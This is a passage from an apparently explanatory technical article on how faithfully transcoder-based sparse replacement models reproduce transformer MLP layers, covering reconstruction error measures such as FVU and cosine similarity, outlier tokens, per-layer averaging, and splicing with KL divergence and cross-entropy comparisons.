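# Measuring how faithfully a sparse replacement model reproduces the original network

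## What a sparse replacement model is and what fidelity to the original means

A sparse replacement model is a copy of a neural network in which researchers have swapped some hard-to-interpret parts for wider approximations whose units are mostly inactive and easier to interpret. Researchers use these models in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal steps lead a network from its input to its output. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and researchers usually replace the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Fidelity is how closely the replacement's behavior matches the original's, and findings about the replacement hold for the original only to that extent. There are several ways to measure fidelity, and they do not always agree.

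### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block holds an attention layer and an MLP layer, and each of these adds its output to the running vector instead of overwriting it. At any depth the vector is therefore the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Researchers call it the residual stream and speak of layers reading from it and writing to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one block $l$ at token position $t$ as

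$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

The sum runs over attention heads $h$. Only attention moves information between token positions. Each head at position $t$ takes in vectors from positions 1 to $t$, weighted by an attention pattern. The MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. Normalisation steps rescale the vectors. After the last block, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into a probability distribution over the next token.

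### Why researchers replace the MLP layers

Neurons are poor units for describing an MLP layer because many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they activate on several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), an early response to this problem, learn a large set of directions that reconstruct the activations at one point in the network. Many of those directions match recognisable concepts.

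SAEs describe what the network represents at a point, but not the computation between points. Dunefsky and colleagues explain that an SAE direction is typically a dense combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing how a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it would mean working through all of them. A researcher can measure the connection on one input, but the result holds only for that input. In their example, a feature for Polish surnames drives a later feature on one sentence, but the measurement doesn't show whether English surnames would have driven it too.

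A transcoder predicts the MLP layer's output directly from its input, using sparse features. The direct effect of feature $i$ in one layer on feature $i'$ in a later layer, at the same token, is the activation of feature $i$, which depends on the input, times a fixed dot product of weight vectors.

Researchers disagree about whether neurons are the wrong unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that features closely matching a single neuron make up roughly half of the active features in late layers. The other features did add something. In a test with two-word phrases, the dictionary feature selected for a phrase fired on that phrase in the feature's top activating context for 75.6% of phrases, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. There is still a case for transcoders, but any fidelity claim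 should include thresholded neurons as a baseline.

### Transcoder equations

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) reads from and writes to one layer only. With $x$ as the input to the MLP layer, it computes

$$z(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. Row $i$ of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines which inputs activate feature $i$, and column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector that the feature adds to the output when it is active. The function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero. Dunefsky and colleagues used ReLU, which zeroes negative values. JumpReLU zeroes everything below a positive threshold learned separately for each feature, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

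Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, has 2,560 numbers in its residual stream and 10,240 neurons in each MLP layer. One transcoder for it has about 262,000 features, of which an average of 47 are active per token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the open suite that includes this transcoder. The suite also includes skip transcoders, which add a learned linear map $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to the output so that the features don't have to use capacity on the linear part of the layer's behaviour.

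In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic work that made CLTs the basis of circuit analysis, define it by

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

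Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ contains the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$. The reconstruction at layer 10 sums contributions from features at layers 1 to 10, and a layer-3 feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer from 3 upwards. Setting all decoders with $\ell' \neq \ell$ to zero leaves a set of PLTs, which is why *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) treats PLTs as a degenerate case of CLTs.

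CLTs are attractive because they give shorter explanations. Where a network amplifies the same information over several layers, PLTs need a chain of near-identical features, but a CLT can use just one. On one analogy prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path from input to output of 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. They also warn that a CLT has a different causal structure from the original network, which increases the risk that its mechanisms diverge too.

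### The training loss has no term for the model's output

Ameisen and colleagues train the CLT by minimising

$$\sum_{\ell} \left\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\right\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first part is squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with each feature's activation and then levels off. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ and $c$, and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors. Dunefsky and colleagues use the same squared error for a single layer and penalise the sum of the activations, $\lambda_1\|z(x)\|_1$. McDougall and colleagues penalise the distance between the number of active features and a target number. The details differ, but the loss is usually squared error plus a sparsity penalty.

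That training recipe doesn't use the model's next-token predictions. Squared error depends only on the size of a mistake, but later layers may be very sensitive to errors in some directions and unaffected by errors in others. The training inputs also come from the original model, so a transcoder at layer 12 is never trained on the slightly wrong residual stream that imperfect transcoders at layers 1 to 11 would produce. A low training loss is therefore some evidence that the replacement model's outputs match the original's, but the outputs still have to be compared directly.

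However, McDougall and colleagues finetuned a few of their dictionaries with an extra loss term, the KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions with and without the reconstruction. These dictionaries were optimised partly to match the model's output, so a comparison with ordinary transcoders should mention the finetuning.

### The replacement model and the local replacement model

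Two different objects go by similar names, and mixing them up is the easiest way to misread a fidelity claim.

The replacement model is the original network with its MLP outputs replaced by transcoder outputs. Attention runs as usual and nothing corrects the transcoders' errors, so an error in the first layer changes the input to every later layer. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the idea outside language by replacing all 32 MLPs of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] and comparing pictures on 512 prompts. The replacement kept the composition and the placement of objects but lost fine detail such as textures and sharp edges. This is a good test of a replacement model because it lets the output be wrong and shows how it is wrong.

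Even here, the replacement model keeps the original network's attention layers, so agreement between the two models doesn't show whether anyone can explain the attention. Some newer tools also cover attention. For example, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include sparse attention features alongside the transcoders.

A local replacement model is specific to one prompt. To build it, researchers run the original network on that prompt and record the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators, and the reconstruction error $e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$ at every layer and token position. They then hold all three constant. Each layer now outputs $\hat{y}^{\ell} + e^{\ell}$, which equals $y^{\ell}$, so every later layer receives the same input as in the original and the logits are identical. Researchers freeze these quantities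 so that the input to each feature is a linear sum of contributions from earlier features, embeddings and errors. An attribution graph shows these contributions, with error nodes representing the $e^{\ell}$ terms.

A local replacement model matches the original network exactly by construction, so the match is no evidence of fidelity. A transcoder with all its weights set to zero would produce the same match, because the error terms would supply every MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. The quality of the transcoder does affect how much of the MLP outputs the error terms have to supply, and how the local replacement model behaves when someone changes an activation.

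### Five questions about fidelity

In rough order of strictness, a researcher can ask:

1. Does each layer's output match? The transcoder receives the original's activations, and the researcher compares its output vector with the true one.
2. Does the model's final output match with one layer replaced? Dunefsky and colleagues tested fidelity this way, by measuring how much the next-token loss rises.
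3. Does the final output match with all layers replaced? Now the errors of different layers can add up or interact.
4. How much of the computation on one prompt runs through features, and how much through error nodes? The replacement and completeness scores of an attribution graph address this.
5. Do both models respond alike to interventions, for instance when someone switches a feature off?

The order is only a guide, since a method can do worse on an early question and better on a later one. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction on their output. The resulting replacement model came closer to the original's next-token distribution than transcoders did, though its layer-by-layer reconstruction was clearly worse. The name "replacement score" can also mislead, because the score describes a graph for one prompt and does not test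 the replacement model's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore class it with reconstruction.

Ameisen and colleagues note that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with zero error on its training data might still have learned a different function from the original network's, which would show up on unfamiliar inputs. Interventions produce such inputs, so a perfect match on the training data doesn't establish that the CLT will respond to interventions as the original network does.

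### What each use requires

An attribution graph for a single prompt needs most of that prompt's computation to run through features, but the full replacement model can be mediocre. The largest CLT for 18L, Anthropic's 18-layer research model, matched the original's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts, and the researchers still drew useful graphs from it. They treat such graphs as hypotheses and test them on the original network.

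A replacement model that matches the original's outputs on undisturbed text may still respond differently to an intervention. To support a claim that suppressing feature A will lower the probability of a certain word, the replacement must also respond to that suppression as the original does.

A replacement model needs to be most faithful when it is used as a stand-in for the original, so that conclusions about one count as conclusions about the other. Shabalin and Piotrowski say that the replacement should fully explain the behaviour on its own, and that perturbing it should have the same effect as perturbing the original. This requires the replacement to match the original's outputs with all layers replaced, across the whole range of inputs the conclusions are about, and to match its responses to interventions.

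*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares circuits across four model sizes but uses different kinds of transcoder at different sizes, so a missing circuit might reflect a poor transcoder rather than the model. To check this, the study ran each replacement model on 50 prompts per stage and size. The smallest replacement model agreed with its original on 98.7% of tokens, and the paper concludes that this rules out transcoder quality as the reason one type of circuit was absent at that size. The check is sensible, but the conclusion is slightly too strong, because a replacement model can produce the right token through a different computation.

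### Why every fidelity number needs a sparsity number

A replacement model can easily reach perfect fidelity without making the original layer any easier to understand. If its features are the layer's own neurons and all of them are kept, the replacement is identical to the original. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that an unpruned MLP has a replacement score of 1.0. A learned dictionary with enough active features can come close to the same result, reproducing the layer without explaining it.

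The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active per token. Raising the sparsity penalty lowers L0 and usually worsens the reconstruction, so one architecture yields a curve of trade-offs between the two. For this reason, Dunefsky and colleagues trained several transcoders per model with different penalties. Comparing two methods means little unless their L0 values are about the same.

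L0 values can be misleading to compare because some reports count active features per layer and others count them over all layers. The 47 active features of the Gemma 3 4B transcoder belong to a single layer. That model has 34 layers, so if the other layers are similar, the total is around 1,600 features per token. Ameisen and colleagues report an L0 of 88 for their largest CLT on 18L and 235 for the one on Claude 3.5 Haiku. These appear to be totals, since the paper describes the whole replacement model as having on the order of a hundred active features per token position. A reader who didn't know this could wrongly take 47 to be sparser than 88. L0 also leaves out the linear map of a skip transcoder, which acts on every token and can contribute much of the output.

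## Measuring reconstruction error layer by layer

The reconstruction error is the difference between a transcoder's output and that of the MLP layer it replaces. Expressing this error as a percentage involves several choices, and two groups that choose differently could report 0.4% and 30% for the same transcoder on the same text.

### The procedure

Researchers run the original network on held-out text, which the transcoder did not see in training. They record the MLP's input $x_t^{\ell}$ and output $y_t^{\ell}$ at every layer $\ell$ and token $t$. They then run the transcoder on the recorded inputs and compare its output $\hat{y}_t^{\ell}$ with $y_t^{\ell}$. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about two million in total, for an earlier suite of dictionaries, most of them SAEs.

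A CLT reconstructs layer 10 from the inputs to layers 1 to 10. Each encoder receives the original network's activations. One badly trained feature can spoil the reconstruction at several layers, but it can't change the input to any of them.

The recording points must match those used in training. In the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, McDougall and colleagues take the transcoder's input just after the normalisation step that precedes the MLP. A user who records the residual stream before that step will feed vectors of the wrong scale to the encoder.

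### Error measures and what they leave out

Leaving out the layer index, the mean squared error over $T$ tokens is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\|y_t - \hat{y}_t\|^2$$

Some code also divides the squared error by the number of dimensions. MSE has no natural scale, so a value of 0.5 may be excellent for one layer and poor for another. Lieberum and colleagues note that raw activations can vary in size by several orders of magnitude between layers and recording sites.

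Dividing by the size of the true outputs fixes this. There are two common denominators:

$$\text{normalised error} = \frac{\sum_t \|y_t - \hat{y}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|y_t\|^2}, \qquad \text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \|y_t - \hat{y}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|y_t - \bar{y}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the mean output over all tokens. FVU stands for fraction of variance unexplained, and variance explained is $1 - \text{FVU}$. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and always outputting $\bar{y}$ gives an FVU of 1. FVU can also exceed 1, as it did when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of Gemma 3 4B and applied no correction.

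The names aren't consistent between papers. Lieberum and colleagues treat "normalized loss" as another name for FVU. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports an "L2 norm error ratio", which is the average length of the error vector divided by the average length of the output. This ratio isn't squared, so if every token has the same relative error, a ratio of 0.3 corresponds to a normalised error of 9%.

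Cosine similarity compares directions:

$$\cos_t = \frac{y_t \cdot \hat{y}_t}{\|y_t\|\,\|\hat{y}_t\|}$$

Researchers usually average cosine similarity over tokens. It ignores vector length, so a transcoder whose outputs are all exactly twice as large as they should be has a cosine similarity of 1 and a normalised error of 100%. Even a high cosine similarity can leave considerable error. The best possible rescaling of $\hat{y}_t$ gives a normalised error of $1 - \cos_t^2$ on token $t$, so a cosine similarity of 0.9 leaves an error of at least 19%.

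Like the training loss, these measures do not account for how sensitive later layers are to a given error. Lieberum and colleagues use the increase in the model's loss as their main measure and FVU as a secondary one.

### Subtracting the mean

The two denominators differ by the squared length of the mean output:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \|y_t\|^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \|y_t - \bar{y}\|^2 + \|\bar{y}\|^2$$

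Suppose the mean accounts for 75% of the average squared norm. A normalised error of 10% then corresponds to an FVU of 40%. Outputting the mean for every token, with no active features, would already reduce the normalised error to 25%.

The chess study may be an example of this. All of its replacement layers had an L2 norm error ratio below 0.3 and variance explained above 0.6. The first limit suggests a squared error under about 9%, while the second allows up to 40%. A single layer could be near both limits if the mean made up most of its output.

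FVU is the better default because it doesn't count reproducing a constant as explained variance. This matters especially when comparing architectures. A PLT usually has a decoder bias, which can supply the mean without using any features. The CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues have no bias terms, so any constant part of the output has to come from active features.

Cosine similarity has the same weakness. If the outputs have a large mean, even those for unrelated tokens will point in similar directions. Subtracting the mean $\bar{y}$ from both vectors before comparing them removes this effect.

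### Pooling over tokens or averaging per-token ratios

The FVU formula above is pooled: it adds up the errors of all tokens, adds up their variances, and divides once. The alternative is to compute a ratio for each token and then average the ratios:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{\|y_t - \hat{y}_t\|^2}{\|y_t - \bar{y}\|^2}$$

These can give wildly different answers. Take 100 tokens. For 99 of them, the output has a squared norm of 1 (measured from the mean) and the transcoder's squared error is 0.3. The last token has a squared norm of 10,000 and a squared error of 10. Then

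$$\text{pooled FVU} = \frac{99 \times 0.3 + 10}{99 \times 1 + 10{,}000} = \frac{39.7}{10{,}099} \approx 0.4\%$$

$$\text{mean of ratios} = \frac{99 \times 0.3 + 0.001}{100} \approx 30\%$$

A transcoder can explain 99.6% of the variance overall while missing 30% of the variance on 99 tokens out of 100. This can happen when the remaining token's activation is so large that it accounts for 99% of the total variance, though it contributes only a quarter of the error.

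Tokens with very small outputs can dominate the mean of ratios. If one of the 99 ordinary tokens had a squared norm of 0.001 and an error of 0.1, its ratio would be 100, and the mean would rise from 30% to about 129% even though the transcoder's total error would fall. The median ratio would stay at 30%, so it is a useful third number.

### Very large activations at the first token

The example is artificial, but real models do have tokens like this. At a few token positions, often the first, a few dimensions have unusually large values, which researchers call massive activations. These values tend to be mostly independent of the text, and they are connected with attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention from other positions.

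The best measurements of their effect come from SAEs on the residual stream. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at the first principal component, the single direction along which activations vary most. In the middle layers of their ten language models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along it. If $w_1$ is that share, the reported FVU splits into two parts:

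$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

The SAEs reconstructed the first component almost perfectly, so the total FVU was close to $(1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$. For Qwen-2.5-7B, they explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. The total FVU therefore understated the error outside that component by a factor of about 890.

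This can also rank dictionaries incorrectly. Delisle and Tan trained an SAE on the same model's activations after whitening them, or rescaling them so that no direction dominated. Compared with a standard SAE, its error outside the first component was 39.4% lower, but its total error was 2.4 times as high. Anyone choosing by total FVU would have picked the standard SAE, even though it was worse across all the other directions combined.

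The percentages don't carry over to transcoders, which reproduce the output of a single MLP layer and not the whole residual stream. Once a layer writes an outlier, it stays in the residual stream for many layers but doesn't appear in their MLP outputs. But massive activations come from early MLP layers, so transcoders for those layers are exposed to the same problem. When Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base in *Cross-Layer TopK*, they discarded any token whose activation norm at any layer was more than 20 times the batch average. Almost all of the discarded tokens were the first in their sequence.

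Researchers also use several other rules to leave tokens out. Lieberum and colleagues mask the special tokens for padding and for the start and end of a sequence. Shabalin and Piotrowski drop the first two positions when they compare replacement models. A rule based on position doesn't work for every model. Delisle and Tan found that removing the first position cut the first component's share of variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A rule based on norm would be safer there. In the Qwen Scope SAEs, removing the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme norms brought the error outside the first component to within about 3% of the total error. Without the filter, it was 92 to 220 times as large.

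Leaving tokens out makes the FVU more informative about ordinary text, but it then doesn't measure the error on those tokens. Zhuo and colleagues excluded outliers from training as well as from evaluation, so their CLT was not trained to reconstruct them. A full replacement model still has to process the first token, and later positions may attend to it heavily. It is best to report the error on excluded tokens separately.

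### Measuring before or after normalisation

Scaling the activations and their reconstructions by the same constant does not change FVU, because the constant cancels between numerator and denominator. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, scale activations by one fixed number per site during training and then fold that number into the weights.

Normalising each token separately changes the result. Most models add the MLP output directly to the residual stream, but Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 first pass it through another normalisation step. This step gives every token roughly the same size, then applies a learned scale to each dimension. As a result, very large tokens lose most of their extra weight in a pooled FVU, while dimensions with a large learned scale gain weight. The effect of per-token normalisation can be large. Delisle and Tan found that, on the original activations, the error of an OpenAI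 dictionary for GPT-2 outside the first component was 10.9 times its total error. On normalised activations, it was 1.03 times the total error.

Shabalin and Piotrowski note that the Gemma Scope transcoders predict the output after the extra step. It makes sense to measure them there, since that output is what the network adds to the residual stream, but it means that FVU measures slightly different things for Gemma and Llama. The learned scale can also distort other comparisons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the derivatives of transcoders and MLP layers by cosine similarity, they had to divide out the scale. Otherwise, in many layers, fewer than ten features or neurons aligned with the scale would have dominated the result.

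### Averaging over layers

Zhuo and colleagues compute an FVU for each layer and take the plain average:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\text{FVU}^{\ell}$$

Averaging the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) across layers counts each layer equally. Dividing the total error by the total variance would instead give more weight to the layers with the largest outputs. Suppose one layer has a variance of 1 and an error of 0.4, and another has a variance of 100 and an error of 4. Their FVUs are 40% and 4%, so the average is 22%, while the pooled FVU is 4.4%.

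An average can also hide trade-offs between layers. Zhuo and colleagues compared two CLTs, each with 360 active features per token. One used 10 features in every layer, while the other, which they call Cross-Layer TopK, used the 360 strongest features across the whole network. Their average reconstruction errors were similar, at 27.64% and 27.07%. But with Cross-Layer TopK, the error was lower in 27 layers, by up to 2.0 percentage points, and higher in the last nine, by up to 2.2 points. A researcher who mainly cares about the late layers would be better served by the first CLT, despite its higher average error.

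### Which layers are hardest

In Zhuo and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 10 features per layer, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was about 5% to 12% in the first few of the 36 layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. Cross-Layer TopK used the most features in the middle of the network, with 12 to 14 in most of layers 10 to 22 and a peak of 14.36 in layer 16. It used only 0.90 in layer 36.

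In a CLT, the reconstruction at layer 36 can use features from all 36 layers, while layer 1 has only its own 10 features. Some of the improvement in the last layers may come from this larger supply. It can't explain the high error in the middle layers, since layer 16 can use 160 features and its reconstruction is still far worse than layer 1's.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes the same shape for transcoders on Pythia-6.9B, with the middle layers hardest. Its results for Llama-2-7B-chat are less reliable. It reports more than 98% variance explained for all 32 layers in one passage, but lower values in layers 3 to 10 and a partial collapse at layer 3 in a note to the results. It attributes these problems to using the same sparsity coefficient in every layer. A layer may therefore have high reconstruction error because of poor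 training settings rather than because it is inherently difficult to reconstruct.

Outliers can also distort a layer-by-layer error profile. In the residual stream of Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that the first component held 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer. Suppose an SAE reconstructed that component perfectly and missed 30% of the remaining variance at each of these layers. Its reported FVU would be about 2% at layer 12 and 27% at the last layer. The last layer would look far harder to reconstruct, even though the SAE did equally well on the remaining variance at both.

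The middle layers of language models are probably the hardest to reconstruct, but the evidence comes from only a few models. Any new profile of error by layer should include the number of active features per layer and the rule for excluding tokens.

### Published figures for the largest CLTs

Ameisen and colleagues reported an average normalised error of about 11.5% for their largest CLT on 18L and 21.7% for their largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each was the lowest error in a series of CLTs of increasing size.

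| Source | Model | Features in total | Active features per token, all layers | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18L | 10 million | 88 | about 11.5% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | about 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% |

The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had three times as many features as the one for 18L, and 2.7 times as many were active per token, yet its error was almost twice as high. This is presumably partly because a more capable model does more in each layer. The researchers also added finetuning data when training the Haiku CLT, whereas they trained the 18L CLT only on pretraining text.

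Open-source CLTs for smaller models have reconstruction errors in a similar range. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026), which presents a software library for training CLTs, reports variance explained of about 0.7 to 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, or an FVU of 20% to 30%.

These figures suggest that a good CLT on a language model leaves roughly 10% to 30% of the MLP outputs unexplained. They aren't a sound basis for ranking the methods, because the models, texts and dictionary sizes all differ, and a normalised error isn't always an FVU. If the denominator for 18L includes the mean, the corresponding FVU would be higher than 11.5%.

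### When a high error comes from a loading mistake

A bad score can come from running the transcoder incorrectly. Shabalin and Piotrowski found this with an open skip transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, whose release didn't state the activation function. With the same weights, they measured an FVU of 0.15 using TopK and 0.99 using ReLU.

The transcoder has about 131,000 features, and TopK keeps 32 of them per token. If only 1% of the features had positive values, ReLU would keep about 1,300. The sum of the extra decoder vectors can easily be much larger than the correct reconstruction.

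An FVU of 0.99 is about as good as always outputting the mean. If a published transcoder scores near or above 1, users should check their setup before concluding that the transcoder is worthless. The quickest check is L0, which will usually be far from the published value if the activation function is wrong. If cosine similarity is high but FVU is poor, the output vectors have the right directions but the wrong lengths, perhaps because the user skipped a normalisation factor. If both are poor, likely causes include the wrong activation function, the wrong layer, or an output recorded on the wrong side of a normalisation step.

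A milder mismatch can occur even when the user loads everything correctly. Zhuo and colleagues also tested a variant of TopK that selects the strongest features over a whole training batch. When the model processes a single text, there is no such batch, so the method uses a fixed threshold for each feature instead. The estimated thresholds were too high, and the number of active features per token fell from 360 to 289. FVU rose from 26.98% during training to 29.04% on validation text. The training figure would have made this variant the best of the four methods they compared, but on validation text it ranked behind both of the other TopK variants.

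## Replacing one layer and measuring the change in loss and output distribution

Replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder that misses 20% of the layer's output variance might barely change the model's predictions or might badly damage them, depending on how later layers respond to the missing part. Researchers measure the effect by splicing, which means running the model with the transcoder's output in place of the layer's, and comparing the predictions with the original model's.

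### The splicing procedure

1. Run the original network on held-out text and record its next-token distribution at every position.
2. Run it again on the same text. At the chosen layer, feed the MLP's input to the transcoder and add the transcoder's output to the residual stream instead of the MLP's. Do this at every position.
3. Let all later layers run normally on the altered residual stream.
4. Compare the two distributions at each position, then average over positions.

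Both runs predict each token of a fixed passage from the tokens before it, so their predictions can be compared position by position. If each model generated its own continuation instead, the texts would soon differ and this comparison would mean little.

The layers before the spliced one run exactly as in the original network, so the transcoder receives the same activations, and the error it adds to the residual stream is the one FVU measures. This also holds for a CLT. Splicing adds a measurement of how that error affects the rest of the network. Attention carries errors forward to later positions, so the prediction at position 200 can depend on the transcoder's errors at all of the first 200 positions.

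With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the full output distributions at two million positions contain 100 billion numbers. It is easier to run both versions of the network on one batch at a time and store only the summary measures.

Running the procedure once with the MLP's true output as the replacement is a useful check on the code. The predictions should be identical to the original model's, and if they aren't, the code is replacing the wrong thing. Numerical precision is less of a worry, since Lieberum and colleagues found that running Gemma 2 and its dictionaries in 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic had a negligible effect on the loss increase from splicing.

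### Cross-entropy increase, KL divergence and top-1 agreement

Let $p_t$ be the original's next-token distribution at position $t$, $q_t$ the spliced model's, and $w_{t+1}$ the token that actually comes next in the text. The cross-entropy increase is the rise in next-token prediction loss:

$$\Delta\text{CE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p_t(w_{t+1}) - \log q_t(w_{t+1})\right]$$

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. An increase of 0.1 nats means the spliced model gives the correct token about 10% less probability than the original does, as a geometric average over positions.

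KL divergence compares the whole distributions:

$$\text{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t) = \sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of the arguments. Suppose the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, while the spliced model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Then $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is 1.61 nats, but $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is only 0.64. With the original first, the divergence is large when the spliced model gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the original. This direction is usually more useful for testing fidelity, but a report should state which one it uses.

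Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure how much the probabilities differ. If the original gives its two leading tokens probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40 and the spliced model swaps those values, the models disagree even though the KL divergence is only about 0.0002 nats. They agree if the original gives two tokens 0.9 and 0.1 and the spliced model gives them 0.51 and 0.49, but the KL divergence is then 0.35 nats. Top-1 agreement is therefore best read alongside KL divergence.

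An average KL divergence can also be misleading. If the divergence is 0.01 nats at 99 positions and 5 nats at one, the mean is 0.06. A reader would probably assume a small change everywhere, although most of the divergence is at a single position. Reporting the median and a high percentile would show this.

### How an unchanged loss can hide changed predictions

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next. Suppose the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the spliced model gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The change in loss depends entirely on which token appears in the text:

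| True next token | Original loss | Spliced loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.51 | 1.20 | +0.69 |
| Second | 1.20 | 0.51 | −0.69 |
| Third | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |

If the third token is the true one, the loss doesn't change at all. But the model now has a different favourite, and the KL divergence is

$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.3} + 0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.6} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.1} = 0.3\log 2 \approx 0.21 \text{ nats}$$

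Increases and decreases in cross-entropy can also cancel across positions. Suppose this swap happens at every position, and the first and second tokens are each correct 45% of the time. The average cross-entropy increase is then zero, even though the KL divergence is 0.21 nats at every position and top-1 agreement is 0%.

There is a general formula behind this. If $r$ is the true distribution of next tokens in the text, the expected cross-entropy increase at one position is

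$$\sum_v r(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} = \text{KL}(r\,\|\,q) - \text{KL}(r\,\|\,p)$$

The cross-entropy increase is the spliced model's loss on the text minus the original model's loss. Two models can have the same loss but different output distributions. The increase can even be negative, because the original model is not a perfect predictor and the replacement layer's error may happen to improve its predictions.

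Lieberum and colleagues spliced SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B into the residual stream of the instruction-tuned version, and found that the average loss on the user's side of conversations sometimes fell. They attribute this to the later training, which teaches the model to write good replies but not to stay good at predicting what users write. The lower loss doesn't mean that the spliced model is more faithful than the original, because the original matches its own behavior perfectly.

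If the text is sampled from the original model without adjusting its probabilities, then $r = p$, the second term of the formula disappears, and the expected cross-entropy increase equals the KL divergence. Researchers who have code only for measuring loss can therefore estimate the KL divergence by evaluating on text that the original model generated.

That estimate is noisier than a direct calculation because cross-entropy uses one sampled token per position, whereas KL divergence averages over the whole vocabulary. In the three-token example with text from the original model, the KL divergence is exactly 0.21 at each position, but individual changes in loss range from −0.69 to +0.69 around a mean of 0.21. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 nats would take about 3,900 independent positions. This noise matters most when researchers divide the data finely. When Lieberum and colleagues broke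 down the loss increase by position in the sequence, it was too noisy to measure the effect of position reliably.

The increase in cross-entropy is useful for judging how well the spliced model predicts text. But fidelity means matching the original model, including its mistakes, and KL divergence measures that more directly.

### Loss recovered and the choice of baseline

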